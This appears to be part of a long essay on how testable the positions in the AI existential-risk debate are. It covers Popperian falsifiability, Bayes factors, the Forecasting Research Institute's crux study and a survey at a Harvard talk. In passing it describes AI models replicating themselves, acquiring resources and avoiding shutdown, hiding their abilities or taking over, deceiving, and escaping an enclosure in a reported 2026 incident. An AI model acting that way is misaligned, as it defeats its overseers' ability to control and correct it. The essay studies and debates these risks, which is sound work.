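Optimists have also had failed predictions, such as the superforecasters' very low probability for a gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025. A capability sceptic might respond that competition mathematics never required the general ability that would make AI powerful. That is reasonable if the sceptic had said so beforehand. But a sceptic who had cited olympiad problems as something AI could not do had given a high probability to the assumption that they require general ability, and should lose much more confidence in their view. Either sceptic could offer a new test of their view by naming a task that does require general ability and predicting that AI will keep failing at it.

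Narayanan and Kapoor had less to revise. *AI as Normal Technology* already assumed in April 2025 that adoption would be slow and that benchmarks were unrealistic, so they did not invent either assumption to explain later results. But they describe the core of their thesis, that a long chain of causes separates a gain in capability from its effect on society, as a very weak claim that many readers find "almost tautological". Nearly any result would be consistent with such a weak claim, so a consistent result gives it little support.

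Narayanan and Kapoor also make some much bolder claims. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Scott Alexander, one of the people behind *AI 2027*, disputes their reasoning, so these are new predictions in Lakatos's sense. Their essay also explained why they thought the field was nowhere close to recursive self-improvement. That judgement looks weaker since the AI Futures Project's November 2026 estimate of how much AI is speeding up one company's progress. If it proves wrong, they can still appeal to bottlenecks outside the AI, which no improvement in its design would remove. They made this argument in 2025, so it would not be an excuse made up afterwards, but they would have to give up their claim that self-improvement was distant.

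With Bommasani, they have since turned their doubts about benchmarks into a prediction others can check, namely that AI will lag on open-ended tasks. Their first trials of AI-written research papers fit the prediction, and better models will be given the same test. If those models succeed and the group then finds another reason to discount the result, the series will have begun to degenerate.

The assumption of slow adoption is harder to assess, because the two sides disagree about what has already happened. *AI as Normal Technology* looked at about 50 uses of machine learning to predict what individuals will do, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, and found that most still rely on decades-old statistical methods. It attributed this largely to safety concerns, and predicted that AI would continue to spread slowly where mistakes can do serious harm. The AI Futures Project replies that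 these examples come from the most cautious institutions. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year. It expects the boldest adopters to set the pace, and considers AI companies, governments and armed forces the most important of them.

Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that a doctor who consults a chatbot still makes the decision, so AI has not yet taken over the risky part of the task. That distinction would be fair, but it would narrow the original prediction. They would need to say how heavily doctors would have to rely on chatbots for that to count as rapid adoption.

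Narayanan and Kapoor's essay had already addressed one set of figures that seemed to count against slow adoption. In August 2024, 40% of American adults were using generative AI, within two years of the first mass-market product, while personal computers had taken three years to reach 20%. Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that a computer cost far more, and that most people used AI so seldom that it took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. The AI Futures Project regards this as an attempt to explain away the evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor did already know the figures when they offered the explanation, but it suggests a further test. If adoption is slow in the sense they mean, AI's share of working hours should rise gradually even as the models improve.

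The AI Futures Project expects the time people spend using AI to rise quickly, so the two sides have made different forecasts about something surveys can measure. But it has also prepared a defence in case the hours stay low, which is that brief use can still have large effects. It notes that the average person spends only a few minutes a week on Amazon, and that a government official could get a tariff policy from a chatbot in one session.

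## Whether either view of AI risk is unfalsifiable

A person who can always give up another supporting assumption may end up with a view that no observation could count against. Barnett and colleagues think Yudkowsky and Soares hold such a view, and write that a theory is "functionally unfalsifiable" if it makes testable predictions only about future superintelligence. Some pessimists reply that optimism is just as hard to refute. The two sides often mean different things by "unfalsifiable", and the charge is much stronger in some senses than in others.

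### What Popper meant

The philosopher Karl Popper made falsifiability famous in 1934 as a way to separate science from everything else. A claim is falsifiable if some possible observation would contradict it. "All swans are white" is falsifiable because a single black swan would refute it. "There is a white raven somewhere" is unfalsifiable because the bird could always be somewhere people haven't searched. Popper did not think unfalsifiable claims were false or meaningless, and the claim about the raven may well be true.

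Popper objected to theories that could fit any observation. Einstein predicted that the sun would bend starlight, and observers of the 1919 eclipse could have proved him wrong. But Popper thought that a follower of the psychologist Alfred Adler could explain both a man who pushes a child into the water and a man who risks his life to save the child. The follower would say that each man feels inferior and needs to prove that he dares to act.

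In the AI debate, people often call a view unfalsifiable when they mean something else:

- Nobody can test it yet. Copernicus's theory implied a shift in the stars that astronomers could not detect for almost three centuries, but it was falsifiable all along.
- It makes no novel predictions. "The sun will rise tomorrow" would be easy to refute if it were false, but nobody needs a new theory to expect it.
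- It has agreed with a rival so far. Newton's and Einstein's theories give almost the same positions for most planets, so most observations of planets could refute both but could not favour either.

The best-known pessimistic claim is the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book about superintelligence, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It is falsifiable in Popper's sense, because one superintelligence that left people alive would refute it, provided that Yudkowsky and Soares said how long people would have to survive. The claim that AI will kill everyone some day, with no date, is unfalsifiable, because it could still come true however long people survive. A single catastrophe would refute the claim that AI will never cause one, although it might leave no one alive to observe it.

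Another difficulty is that neither a catastrophe nor its absence would contradict an estimate such as 25%. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* makes this objection to every p(doom), high or low. Someone who says 30% can point to the other 70% if no catastrophe happens, and to the 30% if one does. The essay contrasts such figures with that of John Graunt, a London merchant who calculated from parish records in 1662 that about 36 of every 100 children died before the age of six. Anyone could check his figure against the same records, but there are no records of past AI catastrophes to check a p(doom) against.

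This objection sets a standard that almost no probability estimate can meet. A single outcome can strictly refute only estimates of 0% and 100%, which are also the hardest to justify. Popper himself saw that no finite series of results contradicts a probability, and proposed that scientists agree to treat extremely improbable results as refutations. An outcome can also favour one estimate over another, by being more likely under it, without refuting either. But Cosmos Institute is right that evidence from a one-off catastrophe would come too late to guide anyone. The institute recommends testing claims about how AI might go wrong, such as whether a particular kind of training produces deceptive behaviour.

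### The charge against pessimists

In May 2024 Barnett responded to MIRI (2024), which had announced a shift from technical alignment research to policy, communications and technical governance. He understood several people there to put the chance of human extinction from AI this century above 80% unless the world paused development. His own figure was below 20%. His argument, which he and his co-authors took further in 2025, has four steps:

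1. Anyone who is nearly certain of doom is claiming to understand advanced AI very well.
2. Such an understanding should also yield distinctive predictions about what will happen before doom.
3. MIRI's researchers have rarely made such predictions, and no major one has come true.
4. Their near-certainty is therefore unearned.

1a3orn made a similar argument in a comment on *OpenAI could help X-risk by wagering itself*, a forum post suggesting that OpenAI stake its reputation on a testable claim about its ability to control AI. 1a3orn thought pessimists could make risky predictions without any company's help, just as an astronomer who knows that an asteroid will hit the earth should be able to tell people beforehand where in the sky to look.

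Yudkowsky disputes the second step when he says that the end is easier to predict than the path. This is sometimes true. Nobody can say whether a radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute will decay in the next minute, but the chance that it will last an hour is about one in a billion billion. Chemists can often predict where a reaction will settle better than they can predict its intermediate stages. Barnett, who called Yudkowsky's remark a cop-out, accepted the chemical example but replied that theory and experiment both support the chemists' prediction, whereas he had seen no compelling argument for a specific end state after AGI.

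The atom example also supports a weaker form of his second step. The law that predicts the atom's eventual decay also implies that about 500 of 1,000 such atoms will decay in the first minute, which anyone can check. A good theory of an outcome need not predict everything that happens before it, just as the astronomer need not know the asteroid's colour. But it should usually predict something, and a pessimist who thinks AI is an exception has to explain why. Yudkowsky and Soares's explanation is that we can learn little about strong systems from weak ones. But the less we can learn from weak systems, the less anyone can base confidence about strong ones on observation.

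The third step is open to dispute. Sabien, who endorses Yudkowsky and Soares's book, says that MIRI's predictions about how AI would be misaligned at its current level "are being borne out". He lists emergent drives, deception, hacking and brittle proxies (measures of success that stop tracking what people want). These count against the view that AI would be easy to make nice, but much less against the view of Barnett and his co-authors, who expect AI to have human faults.

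In a discussion with Kokotajlo, a prominent pessimist, Barnett also said that he would not call Kokotajlo's views unfalsifiable, because Kokotajlo had made detailed predictions about the next several years. Yet Kokotajlo considers his views a less extreme version of MIRI's, and in the same discussion he put the chance of an outcome about as bad as extinction above 50%. In 2021 he published a forecast of AI up to 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor call its technical predictions "eerily accurate", but add that its predictions about society mostly got the direction of change wrong, as Kokotajlo has conceded. The forecast tested his views on AI progress better than his views on catastrophe, but it shows that a pessimist can make specific predictions.

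Barnett and his co-authors also treat Yudkowsky and Soares's theory as testable when they argue that it predicts visible plots by now. A theory cannot be compatible with every observation and also conflict with the absence of such plots. They could answer that the theory was wrong in its natural form and became untestable when its defenders reinterpreted it. They leave open whether Yudkowsky and Soares reinterpreted their claims or had always stated them vaguely enough to fit anything.

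### Unfalsifiable compared with what?

After talking to Barnett in person, Kokotajlo offered a different account of what "unfalsifiable" means. He thinks a view is falsifiable only relative to a rival. If two views make the same predictions, no observation can favour either, so they are equally unfalsifiable. A critic who prefers "no doom" in that case must rely on a prior or some other argument, because the lack of a test would be an equally good reason to prefer doom.

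A reply to 1a3orn illustrates this with a dog in a burning room. One person predicts that the fire will grow, the room will get hotter and the dog will die. These predictions are falsifiable relative to someone who expects the fire to go out. But if the other person agrees that the fire will grow and thinks the dog will somehow survive, nothing before the end can show which of them is right. According to the reply, pessimists made many correct predictions against people who doubted that AGI would come in their lifetimes, or who expected a collection of tools instead of a single system that acts as an agent.

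Kokotajlo makes a related complaint. He says that MIRI claimed AGI was coming and would kill everyone, while everyone else said that it was not coming and would not kill everyone if it did. In his account, the critics accepted that AGI was coming as evidence accumulated, and then dismissed the rest of MIRI's claim as unfalsifiable.

This is a fair complaint against people who changed their minds in that way. They predicted wrongly and should give some credit to those who predicted correctly. But the complaint doesn't apply to people who had always expected powerful AI and thought it manageable. Another commenter pointed out that in the 1990s Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil forecast AGI within a lifetime, and Kurzweil is well known for his optimism about it. 1a3orn argues that MIRI was also wrong about some things, and reads its early work as predicting that clever algorithms would matter more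 than computing power. The reply to 1a3orn disputes this and credits algorithms with about half of recent progress.

### The price of permitting more outcomes

Another participant in the 2024 discussion argued that one of two opposing views can be falsifiable when the other is not, and gave the belief that Jesus will return as an example. His return tomorrow would refute the view that he never will, but another day without it would refute neither view, so only the sceptical view can be refuted. Kokotajlo answered that each day without a return is still slight evidence against the belief.

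Comparing likelihoods shows that both positions are partly right. Any test that could count against one side could also count against the other, by the same rule that makes a quiet year slight evidence of safety. But a test can count far more heavily against one side. Suppose believers give the return a chance of one in 100,000 in any year and sceptics give it none. A year without the return multiplies the odds that the believers are right by 0.99999, while the return itself would reduce the odds that the sceptics are right to zero.

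A view that permits many outcomes loses support when a rival view's more specific prediction comes true. Suppose a year of AI tests can turn out in five ways. A bold view assigns 80% to one result and 5% to each of the others, while a permissive view assigns 20% to each. If the 80% result occurs, the Bayes factor is 4 in favour of the bold view, and if any other result occurs, it is 4 in favour of the permissive view. No result refutes the permissive view, but if the bold view's prediction comes true three years in a row, the combined factor is 64 in favour of the bold view. Someone who began by giving the bold view a 10% chance against the permissive view would now give it 88%.

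The permissive view avoids this disadvantage only if its holders never commit to giving each of the five results a 20% chance. They could then claim after any result that they had strongly expected it. But giving each result an 80% chance would require a total of 400%, and the probabilities can't add up to more than 100%. This is Popper's complaint about Adler in practice, and the remedy is to write the probabilities down before the result is known.

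Yudkowsky, in *‘Empiricism!’ as Anti-Epistemology*, warns against the opposite mistake of preferring a view because it is easier to refute. One person thinks a coin is fair and another thinks it always lands heads. A single toss has a 50% chance of refuting the second view and no chance of refuting the first, but that is no reason to believe that coins picked up in the street always land heads. The all-heads view gains support only when the coin is tossed and lands heads. Someone who gives that view a prior probability of one in a million should think it slightly more likely than the fair-coin view after 20 heads in a row.

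Most of Yudkowsky's dialogue concerns an investment fund that has always paid investors back 144% after two years. A critic suspects that the fund is a fraud that pays old investors with new investors' money. The fund's spokesperson calls this unfalsifiable because the critic cannot say whether the fund will collapse within the next two years. Yudkowsky compares the fund to AI that is friendly while it is weak. His reply to the spokesperson is sound, since a 50% chance of collapse does not become 0% just because 0% is easier to check.

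However, a person who suspects such a fraud can point to earlier frauds of this kind that collapsed, and an auditor could check whether the money is there. Barnett and 1a3orn want pessimists to offer equivalent evidence for AI. The spokesperson is also a weak opponent. A later reviewer of the dialogue could find nobody in 2024 who argued that AI would be safe simply because it had not killed anyone so far.

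### The same test for optimists

Narayanan and Kapoor are open to a similar charge, since they accept that their central claim can seem "almost tautological". They state it anyway because it contrasts with the belief in impending superintelligence, and they observe that two contradictory worldviews can each seem tautological to the people who hold them. If so, seeming obvious is not evidence that a worldview is true. A real tautology would be compatible with everything the pessimists expect, so the claim contradicts them only if it rules something out, such as AI transforming society within a few years.

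When the *AI 2027* team asked what the world would look like in 2027, Narayanan and Kapoor answered that it would be much like 2025, a prediction people will soon be able to check. They declined to describe 2035 or 2045, for several reasons. They think such scenarios are meaningful only to people who already expect AI to transform the world by some date. They also compare themselves to people at the start of the Industrial Revolution, who could usefully have thought about an industrial world but not about electricity or computers. Finally, they stress that human choices could lead to radically different futures, including the one in *AI 2027*.

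The comparison with the Industrial Revolution is a reasonable defence, but it resembles the defence Barnett called a cop-out. Yudkowsky claims to know the outcome but not how we will get there, while Narayanan and Kapoor describe what comes next and decline to predict the outcome. If neither side has to predict the part it calls unpredictable, they may go a long time without contradicting each other. The point about human choices weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's thesis more. If the events of *AI 2027* took place, they could say that people had chosen badly and that the thesis was sound as advice. They do call it "as much a prescription as a prediction", and advice needs a different kind of support than a prediction does.

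Their two bold predictions, about geopolitical forecasting and persuasion, could be refuted. But they allow the human forecasters to use "simple automated tools", and they expect better AI to improve human performance too. Unless somebody decides in advance which tools count as simple, the forecasting prediction will become harder to refute as the tools improve.

Barnett's optimism is also hard to test early. In 2024 he wrote that the main risks would come long after people had gradually handed control to AI, so by his account the next several years could go well even if the eventual outcome was terrible. His later claim that developers will notice and fix problems as AI advances is easier to test, because a serious fault that survived every attempt to fix it would count against the claim. But he would need to set a deadline for fixing the fault, or he could always say it had not been fixed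 yet.

Neither side can treat the lack of a test as a reason to do nothing. AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* concedes that by the time there is concrete evidence of an existential risk, it may be too late. It adds that governments still have to set priorities, and that they do not worry much about an alien invasion, though nobody can rule one out either.

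### Confidence that did not come from evidence

Barnett's charge is strongest as a complaint about confidence. If optimists and pessimists have made the same predictions so far, the evidence has a Bayes factor of 1 between their views, and each person's estimate still rests on their prior. Someone who is 99% sure of doom must then have reached that figure by argument. That can be legitimate, since mathematicians learn new things without observing anything. But other mathematicians can check a proof line by line, whereas Barnett finds that MIRI's arguments depend on analogies too loose to check.

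Some pessimists say that what they have seen has made them more confident. Different observations would then have made them less confident, so they cannot also hold that nothing yet observable bears on their view. One participant in the 2024 discussion had become more pessimistic partly from watching other people propose alignment plans with visible flaws, and predicted that the field would continue to lack a clear theory of alignment. That prediction could turn out to be wrong, but optimists who expect developers to make AI safe by trial and error may predict the same thing, because their view does not depend on such a theory.

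Very low estimates need as much support as very high ones. Starting from even odds, a person needs a combined Bayes factor of 99 to reach a 99% probability of catastrophe, and one of 999 in the other direction to reach 0.1%. Optimists can reply that even odds are the wrong starting point. Barnett, for example, infers a low prior from the record of technological progress. Cosmos Institute draws on the philosopher Alan Hájek to explain why this does not settle the matter. The record supports a low figure if advanced AI is one more new technology, but no record exists for an unprecedented change in the nature of intelligence. Choosing between these descriptions requires the kind of theoretical judgement that optimists criticise pessimists for relying on.

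The charge of unearned confidence therefore applies to Yudkowsky and Soares, and also to optimists who are nearly certain of safety without independent support for their prior. It applies less to Kokotajlo, whose estimate is less extreme and who makes predictions that others can check. He thinks falsifiability is useful partly for judging people, because fortune-tellers and pundits avoid predictions that their audience would not already make, while good forecasters look for disagreements to bet on. By that standard, he rates MIRI above the average intellectual but below some others who work on AI risk, and he thinks he and Barnett both have more concrete forecasting records than Yudkowsky.

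## How much specific findings would move each camp

People who disagree about AI risk can make their dispute easier to test by stating in advance how a particular finding would change their estimates. In its 2023 study of optimists and pessimists, the Forecasting Research Institute had 22 people do this for dozens of possible findings. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports their answers, and was followed by a journal article, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025). Because participants said what they would believe if each event happened, readers can work out the Bayes factors their answers imply.

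The institute recruited eleven optimists from its 2022 tournament. Nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts, and all had put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1%. The eleven pessimists were AI safety researchers and generalists whom the institute expected to give more than 10%. Over eight weeks, the median optimist spent 80 hours on the project and the median pessimist 31. Participants argued on a forum and in about 35 moderated video calls, where they summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes, mostly questions whose answers would be known by 2030. The institute chose 33 of about 250 ideas for ten-minute forecasts and four for forecasts that took about an hour.

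The median risk estimates moved little, from 0.10% to 0.12% among optimists and from 25% to 20% among pessimists. Six pessimists lowered their estimates and none raised theirs, but the optimists' arguments do not seem to have been the main reason. Three of the six credited new attention to AI risk from governments and the public. Another went from 65% to 55% without becoming much more optimistic, after giving more weight to futures in which AI takes over but some people survive.

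One optimist, whose initial estimate was one in 100 million, said on a call that there was perhaps a 50% chance the estimate would change in the next seven years, and that any change would almost certainly be upward. The optimist then realised, in line with conservation of expected evidence, that the estimate must already be too low, and multiplied it by ten.

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the disagreement: that the two sides had not understood each other, that they expected different things by 2030, that they expected different things later, or that they differed in ways that go beyond AI. Each side summarized the other's arguments accurately, which counts against the first explanation, although some participants still felt misunderstood. To test the second, the researchers needed a way to measure how much the answer to a question would change people's estimates.

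### Two measures of a crux

Let H be the hypothesis that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100, and let C be the event a crux asks about. Both of the institute's measures compare two probabilities for H, p and q, using this quantity:

D(p, q) = p × log(p ÷ q) + (1 − p) × log((1 − p) ÷ (1 − q))

A forecaster's log score is the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. D(p, q) is the average improvement in that score when someone switches from q to p, assuming p is right. It is zero when p and q are equal. Because of the logarithm, a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% counts for more than it would if the measure subtracted percentages.

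The value of information is how much one person expects to learn about H from finding out whether C happens:

value of information = P(C) × D(P(H if C), P(H)) + P(not C) × D(P(H if not C), P(H))

A question has a low value of information if the event is very improbable, however shocking it would be, or if it would barely change a person's estimate. In an example from *adversarial collab*, the Forecasting Research Institute's published data and code for the study, a participant puts the risk at 3% and the chance of a specified wave of AI cyberattacks at 15%. The attacks would leave the risk estimate at 3%, so the question has no value of information for that person. To compare people with very different estimates, the institute divides the value of information by its maximum, which is the value of learning for certain whether H is true.

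The value of discrimination is how much closer two people should expect to be once they know the answer. If their probabilities for H are a and b, the gap between them is G = D(a, b) + D(b, a), and

value of discrimination = G now − [P(C) × G if C happens + P(not C) × G if C does not happen]

A positive value means the two people should expect to converge, and a negative value means they should expect to diverge. Since they usually also disagree about P(C), the institute uses the geometric mean of their odds of C.

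### Good news for one camp, bad news for the other

For at least half the participants in each camp, the best crux was worth 5% to 10% of the maximum. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate this with two imaginary cruxes, one for a pessimist and one for an optimist, each with a 20% chance of happening. The likelihoods and Bayes factors in the table follow from their figures.

| | Pessimist's crux | Optimist's crux |
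|---|---|---|
| Risk estimate now | 25% | 1% |
| Estimate if the event happens | 6.2% | 3.37% |
| Estimate if it does not | 29.7% | 0.41% |
| Chance of the event if a catastrophe is coming | 5% | 67% |
| Chance of the event if none is coming | 25% | 20% |
| Bayes factor if it happens | 0.2 | 3.5 |
| Bayes factor if it does not | 1.27 | 0.4 |
| Share of the maximum value | 5% | 9.5% |

The pessimist would be moved by good news, such as a breakthrough in alignment, and the optimist by bad news, such as a demonstration of harm. If both events happened, the two people would almost agree, at 6.2% and 3.4%. But if the events are independent, the chance of both is only 4%. The chance of neither is 64%, and in that case the two would be further apart than before, at 29.7% and 0.41%. Averaged over all four outcomes, the gap is still 24 percentage points. A question can therefore be very informative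 to each person without giving them any reason to expect agreement.

The 5% to 10% figure is probably an overestimate too. It comes from each person's highest-scoring question out of dozens, most of which they had considered for ten minutes, so some of the top questions will have scored well by luck.

### The best shared crux

The question that did most to bring the camps together was whether, by the end of 2030, the evaluation group ARC Evals (now called METR) or a similar group would conclude that leading AI models can plan their own replication, acquire resources and avoid being switched off "in the wild". Some version of this question was the best convergent crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of an optimist and a pessimist. No other question was best for more than seven pairs.

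The institute illustrates its effect with the median pair, a pessimist and an optimist to whom it gave the aliases Yael and Blake.

| | Yael | Blake | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that evaluators find these abilities | 31.5% | 15% | |
| Risk estimate now | 22.9% | 0.20% | 22.7 |
| Estimate if evaluators find them | 30.5% | 0.22% | 30.3 |
| Estimate if they do not | 19.4% | 0.196% | 19.2 |

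The geometric mean of their odds gives the finding a 22% chance. Using the logarithmic scale, Rosenberg and colleagues calculate that learning the answer should close 5.35% of the gap, reducing it from 22.7 to 21.48 percentage points. Averaging the gaps in percentage points gives almost the same result, 21.7.

Even this small convergence depends on Yael being wrong about the evaluators. If her 31.5% chance of an alarming result is right, the average gap after the answer is still 22.7 points, because her possible estimates average out to her current one. If Blake's 15% is right, the average gap falls to 20.9. The pair expect to converge only because the combined figure of 22% is lower than Yael's. Any narrowing would come from Yael's estimate falling a little after a quiet outcome, while an alarming one would push the two further apart.

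Yael and Blake would both raise their estimates after the alarming result, by Bayes factors of about 1.5 and 1.1, but others disagreed about the direction. Two optimists would raise theirs much more. Kim would go from 0.02% to 5%, a factor of about 260, because an AI that could copy itself in secret might be impossible to hunt down, and Gus would go from 0.5% to 5%, a factor of about 10. Ume, a pessimist, would fall from 60% to 3%, a factor of about 1/50. Ume doubted that anyone would test such abilities in an open environment, and thought that a misaligned system able to pass would probably either hide its abilities or use them to take over, so a system that openly demonstrated them would probably be aligned. These answers are direct evidence that people disagree about likelihoods, within camps as well as between them.

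The participants disagreed just as much about economic growth. Ten said that a year before 2071 in which the world economy grew by more than 15% would raise their estimate of the risk, eight said it would lower it and four said it would make no difference. Vincent, a pessimist, would put the risk at 60% with such growth and 14% without it, reasoning that AI useful enough to produce it would also be powerful enough to be dangerous. Stella, another pessimist, would put the risk at 1% with such growth and 20% without it. The question excluded output from AI outside human control, so she took such growth to mean that people had learned to control very powerful systems.

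### Why the camps wanted different evidence

Apart from the question about evaluators, the cruxes that mattered most to one camp mattered little to the other. The table gives median answers for events by 2030. The starting medians were 25% for pessimists and 0.1% for optimists.

| Event | Chance according to pessimists | Chance according to optimists | Pessimists' risk estimate if it happens | Optimists' risk estimate if it happens |
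|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 3% | 6% | 0.1% |
| Most people who have studied it carefully accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 5% | 2% | 0.1% |
| Two major powers are at war for at least a year | 11.5% | 2% | 40% | 0.2% |
| The median superforecaster puts the risk of extinction from AI at 5% or more | 30% | 5% | 28% | 1% |
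| Top superforecasters are 90% sure that technology able to cause human extinction will exist by 2100 | 40% | 20% | 25% | 0.75% |
| An AI, acting on its own, heavily influences a democratic election | 2% | 0.3% | 20% | 1% |

The pessimists already expected AI to become dangerous by default, so they most wanted to know whether anyone would learn to align it. The optimists thought killing everyone would be very hard and doubted that AI would seek power, so they wanted evidence of a deadly technology or of an AI that had actually grabbed some power. A theoretical solution to alignment would not reassure the optimists, because they had never found the theoretical danger convincing.

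Each camp's best crux was whether people like themselves would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think the participants saw a change of mind among people they trust as a sign that convincing new evidence had appeared, so they probably did not mean they would simply copy their peers. But seven of the nine optimists who answered the question about alignment researchers would not have moved at all. Gus explained that the researchers "seem to think very differently to me" and had not convinced him so far.

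That question was also the one most likely to drive the camps apart. In the median pair, Riley put the risk at 30% and would lower that to 15% if the researchers halved their estimates, or raise it to 33.8% if they did not. Claire put it at one in a billion and would not move either way. Riley gave the researchers a 20% chance of halving their estimates, and Claire gave them 1%. The combined chance is well below Riley's, so the institute expects Riley's estimate to rise and the gap to grow by about 10%. The same arithmetic makes the evaluators' question bring the camps together, because optimists considered both events improbable, but the evaluators' event would alarm the pessimists while halved estimates would reassure them.

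The answers to several questions on popular topics would not move the median person in either camp. The questions included whether the US economy would grow by an average of 4% a year until 2030, whether the US government would require AI testing before release, and whether researchers would publish four peer-reviewed examples of AI models pursuing convergent sub-goals. The wording of the last question may explain its result. Both camps cared about such sub-goals, but one pessimist thought they would not be very difficult to demonstrate, so the examples would reveal little.

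### Disagreements that last beyond 2030

If the best shared crux closes about a twentieth of the gap, most of the disagreement must come from elsewhere, and the study found more of it in long-term forecasts. Participants estimated when AI would first cause one of several very bad outcomes, including extinction, the loss of half the population and a steep fall in human well-being. The median pessimist gave this a 35% chance before 2100, 3% in the following century and 1% from then until 3023. The median optimist gave 7.6%, 12% and 20%. The optimists also saw a 20% chance that people would develop powerful AI by 2100 but not deploy it widely, compared with 4% among pessimists. Optimists therefore place much of the risk after 2100, beyond the period the main question covered, and nothing that happens by 2030 is likely to show whether they are right about the timing.

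The camps also started from different priors. Optimists tended to reason that extinction requires many things to go wrong, and they multiplied the probabilities of each step to get a small number. Pessimists tended to apply the same reasoning to survival, which they thought required many things to go right, and concluded that it was unlikely. Both sides agreed that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but optimists applied this standard to the claim that a species that had lasted hundreds of thousands of years would soon be gone, and pessimists applied it to the claim that people would go on living safely beside something much smarter than they are.

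### The cruxes by late 2026

Most of the questions will not have final answers until 2030, but one appears to have been settled early. The question was whether AI would be responsible for solving at least one of a short list of famous mathematical problems. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which is on the list, came from work with AI in November 2026. The optimists had given a 20% chance that the answer would be yes and the pessimists 10%, so the optimists' forecast was better. The result should hardly affect anyone's view of the risk, because the median optimist had said the answer would be worth nothing, and for the median pessimist it was worth 0.3% of the maximum.

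The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 only partly answers the evaluators' question. It showed that models could get out of an enclosure, but not that they could replicate themselves or survive a determined attempt to switch them off. Another crux was whether a developer would try to disable or destroy an expensive AI after it sought power, for example by hacking autonomously. OpenAI had told its models to hack, so whether the hacking was autonomous is disputable. Anthropic restricted internet access after its own incidents, but that is not the same as destroying a model. The forecasts don't show how much a partial or disputed answer should count.

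The wording of the evaluators' question may cause similar trouble. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary thought that one of its criteria, on one interpretation, would be much harder to meet than the rest and would take a team of human engineers. Blake suspected the opposite problem, that evaluators could pressure a model until it did something that technically counted. If an optimist expects a weak, technical pass and a pessimist expects a frightening one, they might report very different Bayes factors beforehand, even if they would interpret the event the same way once they saw it.

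### How far to trust the answers

The sample was small, and the institute chose its members because they disagreed. The sample therefore cannot show how opinion is distributed, and it leaves out people with estimates in the middle, whom a finding might move more easily. Most of the optimists were superforecasters, while the pessimists came largely through recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, so some of the difference between the camps may reflect their professions. When the institute resampled its participants to see how much the rankings depended on chance, only a few questions reliably stayed near the top.

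The main question also covered only extinction or a collapse lasting a million years. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, whose views were otherwise close to the pessimists', thought extinction was perhaps a fifth as likely as some extremely bad outcome. But a milder definition would not have made the camps agree. The pessimists gave a median probability of 32% that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within five years, while the optimists gave 1%.

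A more serious problem is that people may not know how they would react. Pessimists were asked to estimate the risk if AI caused two disasters, the second larger than the first. After ten minutes' thought, their median estimate was 37%, which made this one of their most alarming cruxes. When they spent about an hour on the question, the median was 17%, lower than their estimate without the disasters, and individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%. Pessimists also tended to say that particular policies would not change their estimates much, yet three of them lowered their estimates during the project because of policy attention to AI. The optimist who had multiplied one in 100 million by ten later revised their estimate again with, in their own words, "frankly very little in the way of logic". An exact Bayes factor calculated from answers like these, given in 2023, may therefore be a poor forecast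 of how people will react.

Participants also considered each crux separately, although several could come true together. A pessimist at 25% who saw two independent pieces of good news, each multiplying the odds by 0.2, would fall to 1.3%. If each had a 20% chance, both would occur only about 5% of the time. Real cruxes are not independent, because a breakthrough in alignment would also change alignment researchers' minds. The second piece of news would then add little to the first. The study can't show how far a decade of evidence would move either camp, but it suggests that no single question on its list is likely to settle the argument.

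### A change of mind at a public event

A simpler study, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026), recorded the audience's estimates of the risk before and after a Harvard book talk in March 2026. Soares, one of the five alignment researchers named in the crux, spoke for 13 minutes about the danger of extinction. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions.

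Of roughly 180 people present, 89 completed both surveys. Their median estimate of the risk if AI companies proceed largely unimpeded rose from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band, and the mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most stayed in the same band, while 29 moved up and six moved down.

| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change in percentage points |
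|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert, by their own description | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The pattern makes sense if people respond to arguments they have not already considered. It also fits the institute's study, in which people who had thought hard about the subject barely changed their views after weeks of debate. The expert row includes only two people, so it is very weak evidence that expertise makes people more hopeful. Familiarity had no significant relationship with people's estimates before the event, which suggests that the newcomers were not simply catching up with a more worried group.

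Kestin and Soares report a likelihood ratio of 3,734 to 1 for the overall shift. This compares the hypothesis that people who changed their answers had a 29 in 35 chance of moving up with the hypothesis that they were equally likely to move either way. The ratio is strong evidence that the shift was not random, but it is not evidence that AI is dangerous, because a persuasive talk in favour of a false claim can move an audience just as far. The attendees had also chosen to hear a talk based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and some may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, although their answers were anonymous. Nobody surveyed them again, so the study cannot show whether the change lasted or, with only one talk by a pessimist, whether an optimist would have moved the same audience down.

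## What each camp has said in advance would change its mind

The optimists and pessimists in the Forecasting Research Institute's study said how dozens of events would change their estimates, but only because researchers asked them to. People who argue about AI risk in public seldom do this. A useful advance statement specifies a finding that anyone can check by a stated date, the probability each side gives it, and how it would change the speaker's estimate of the risk.

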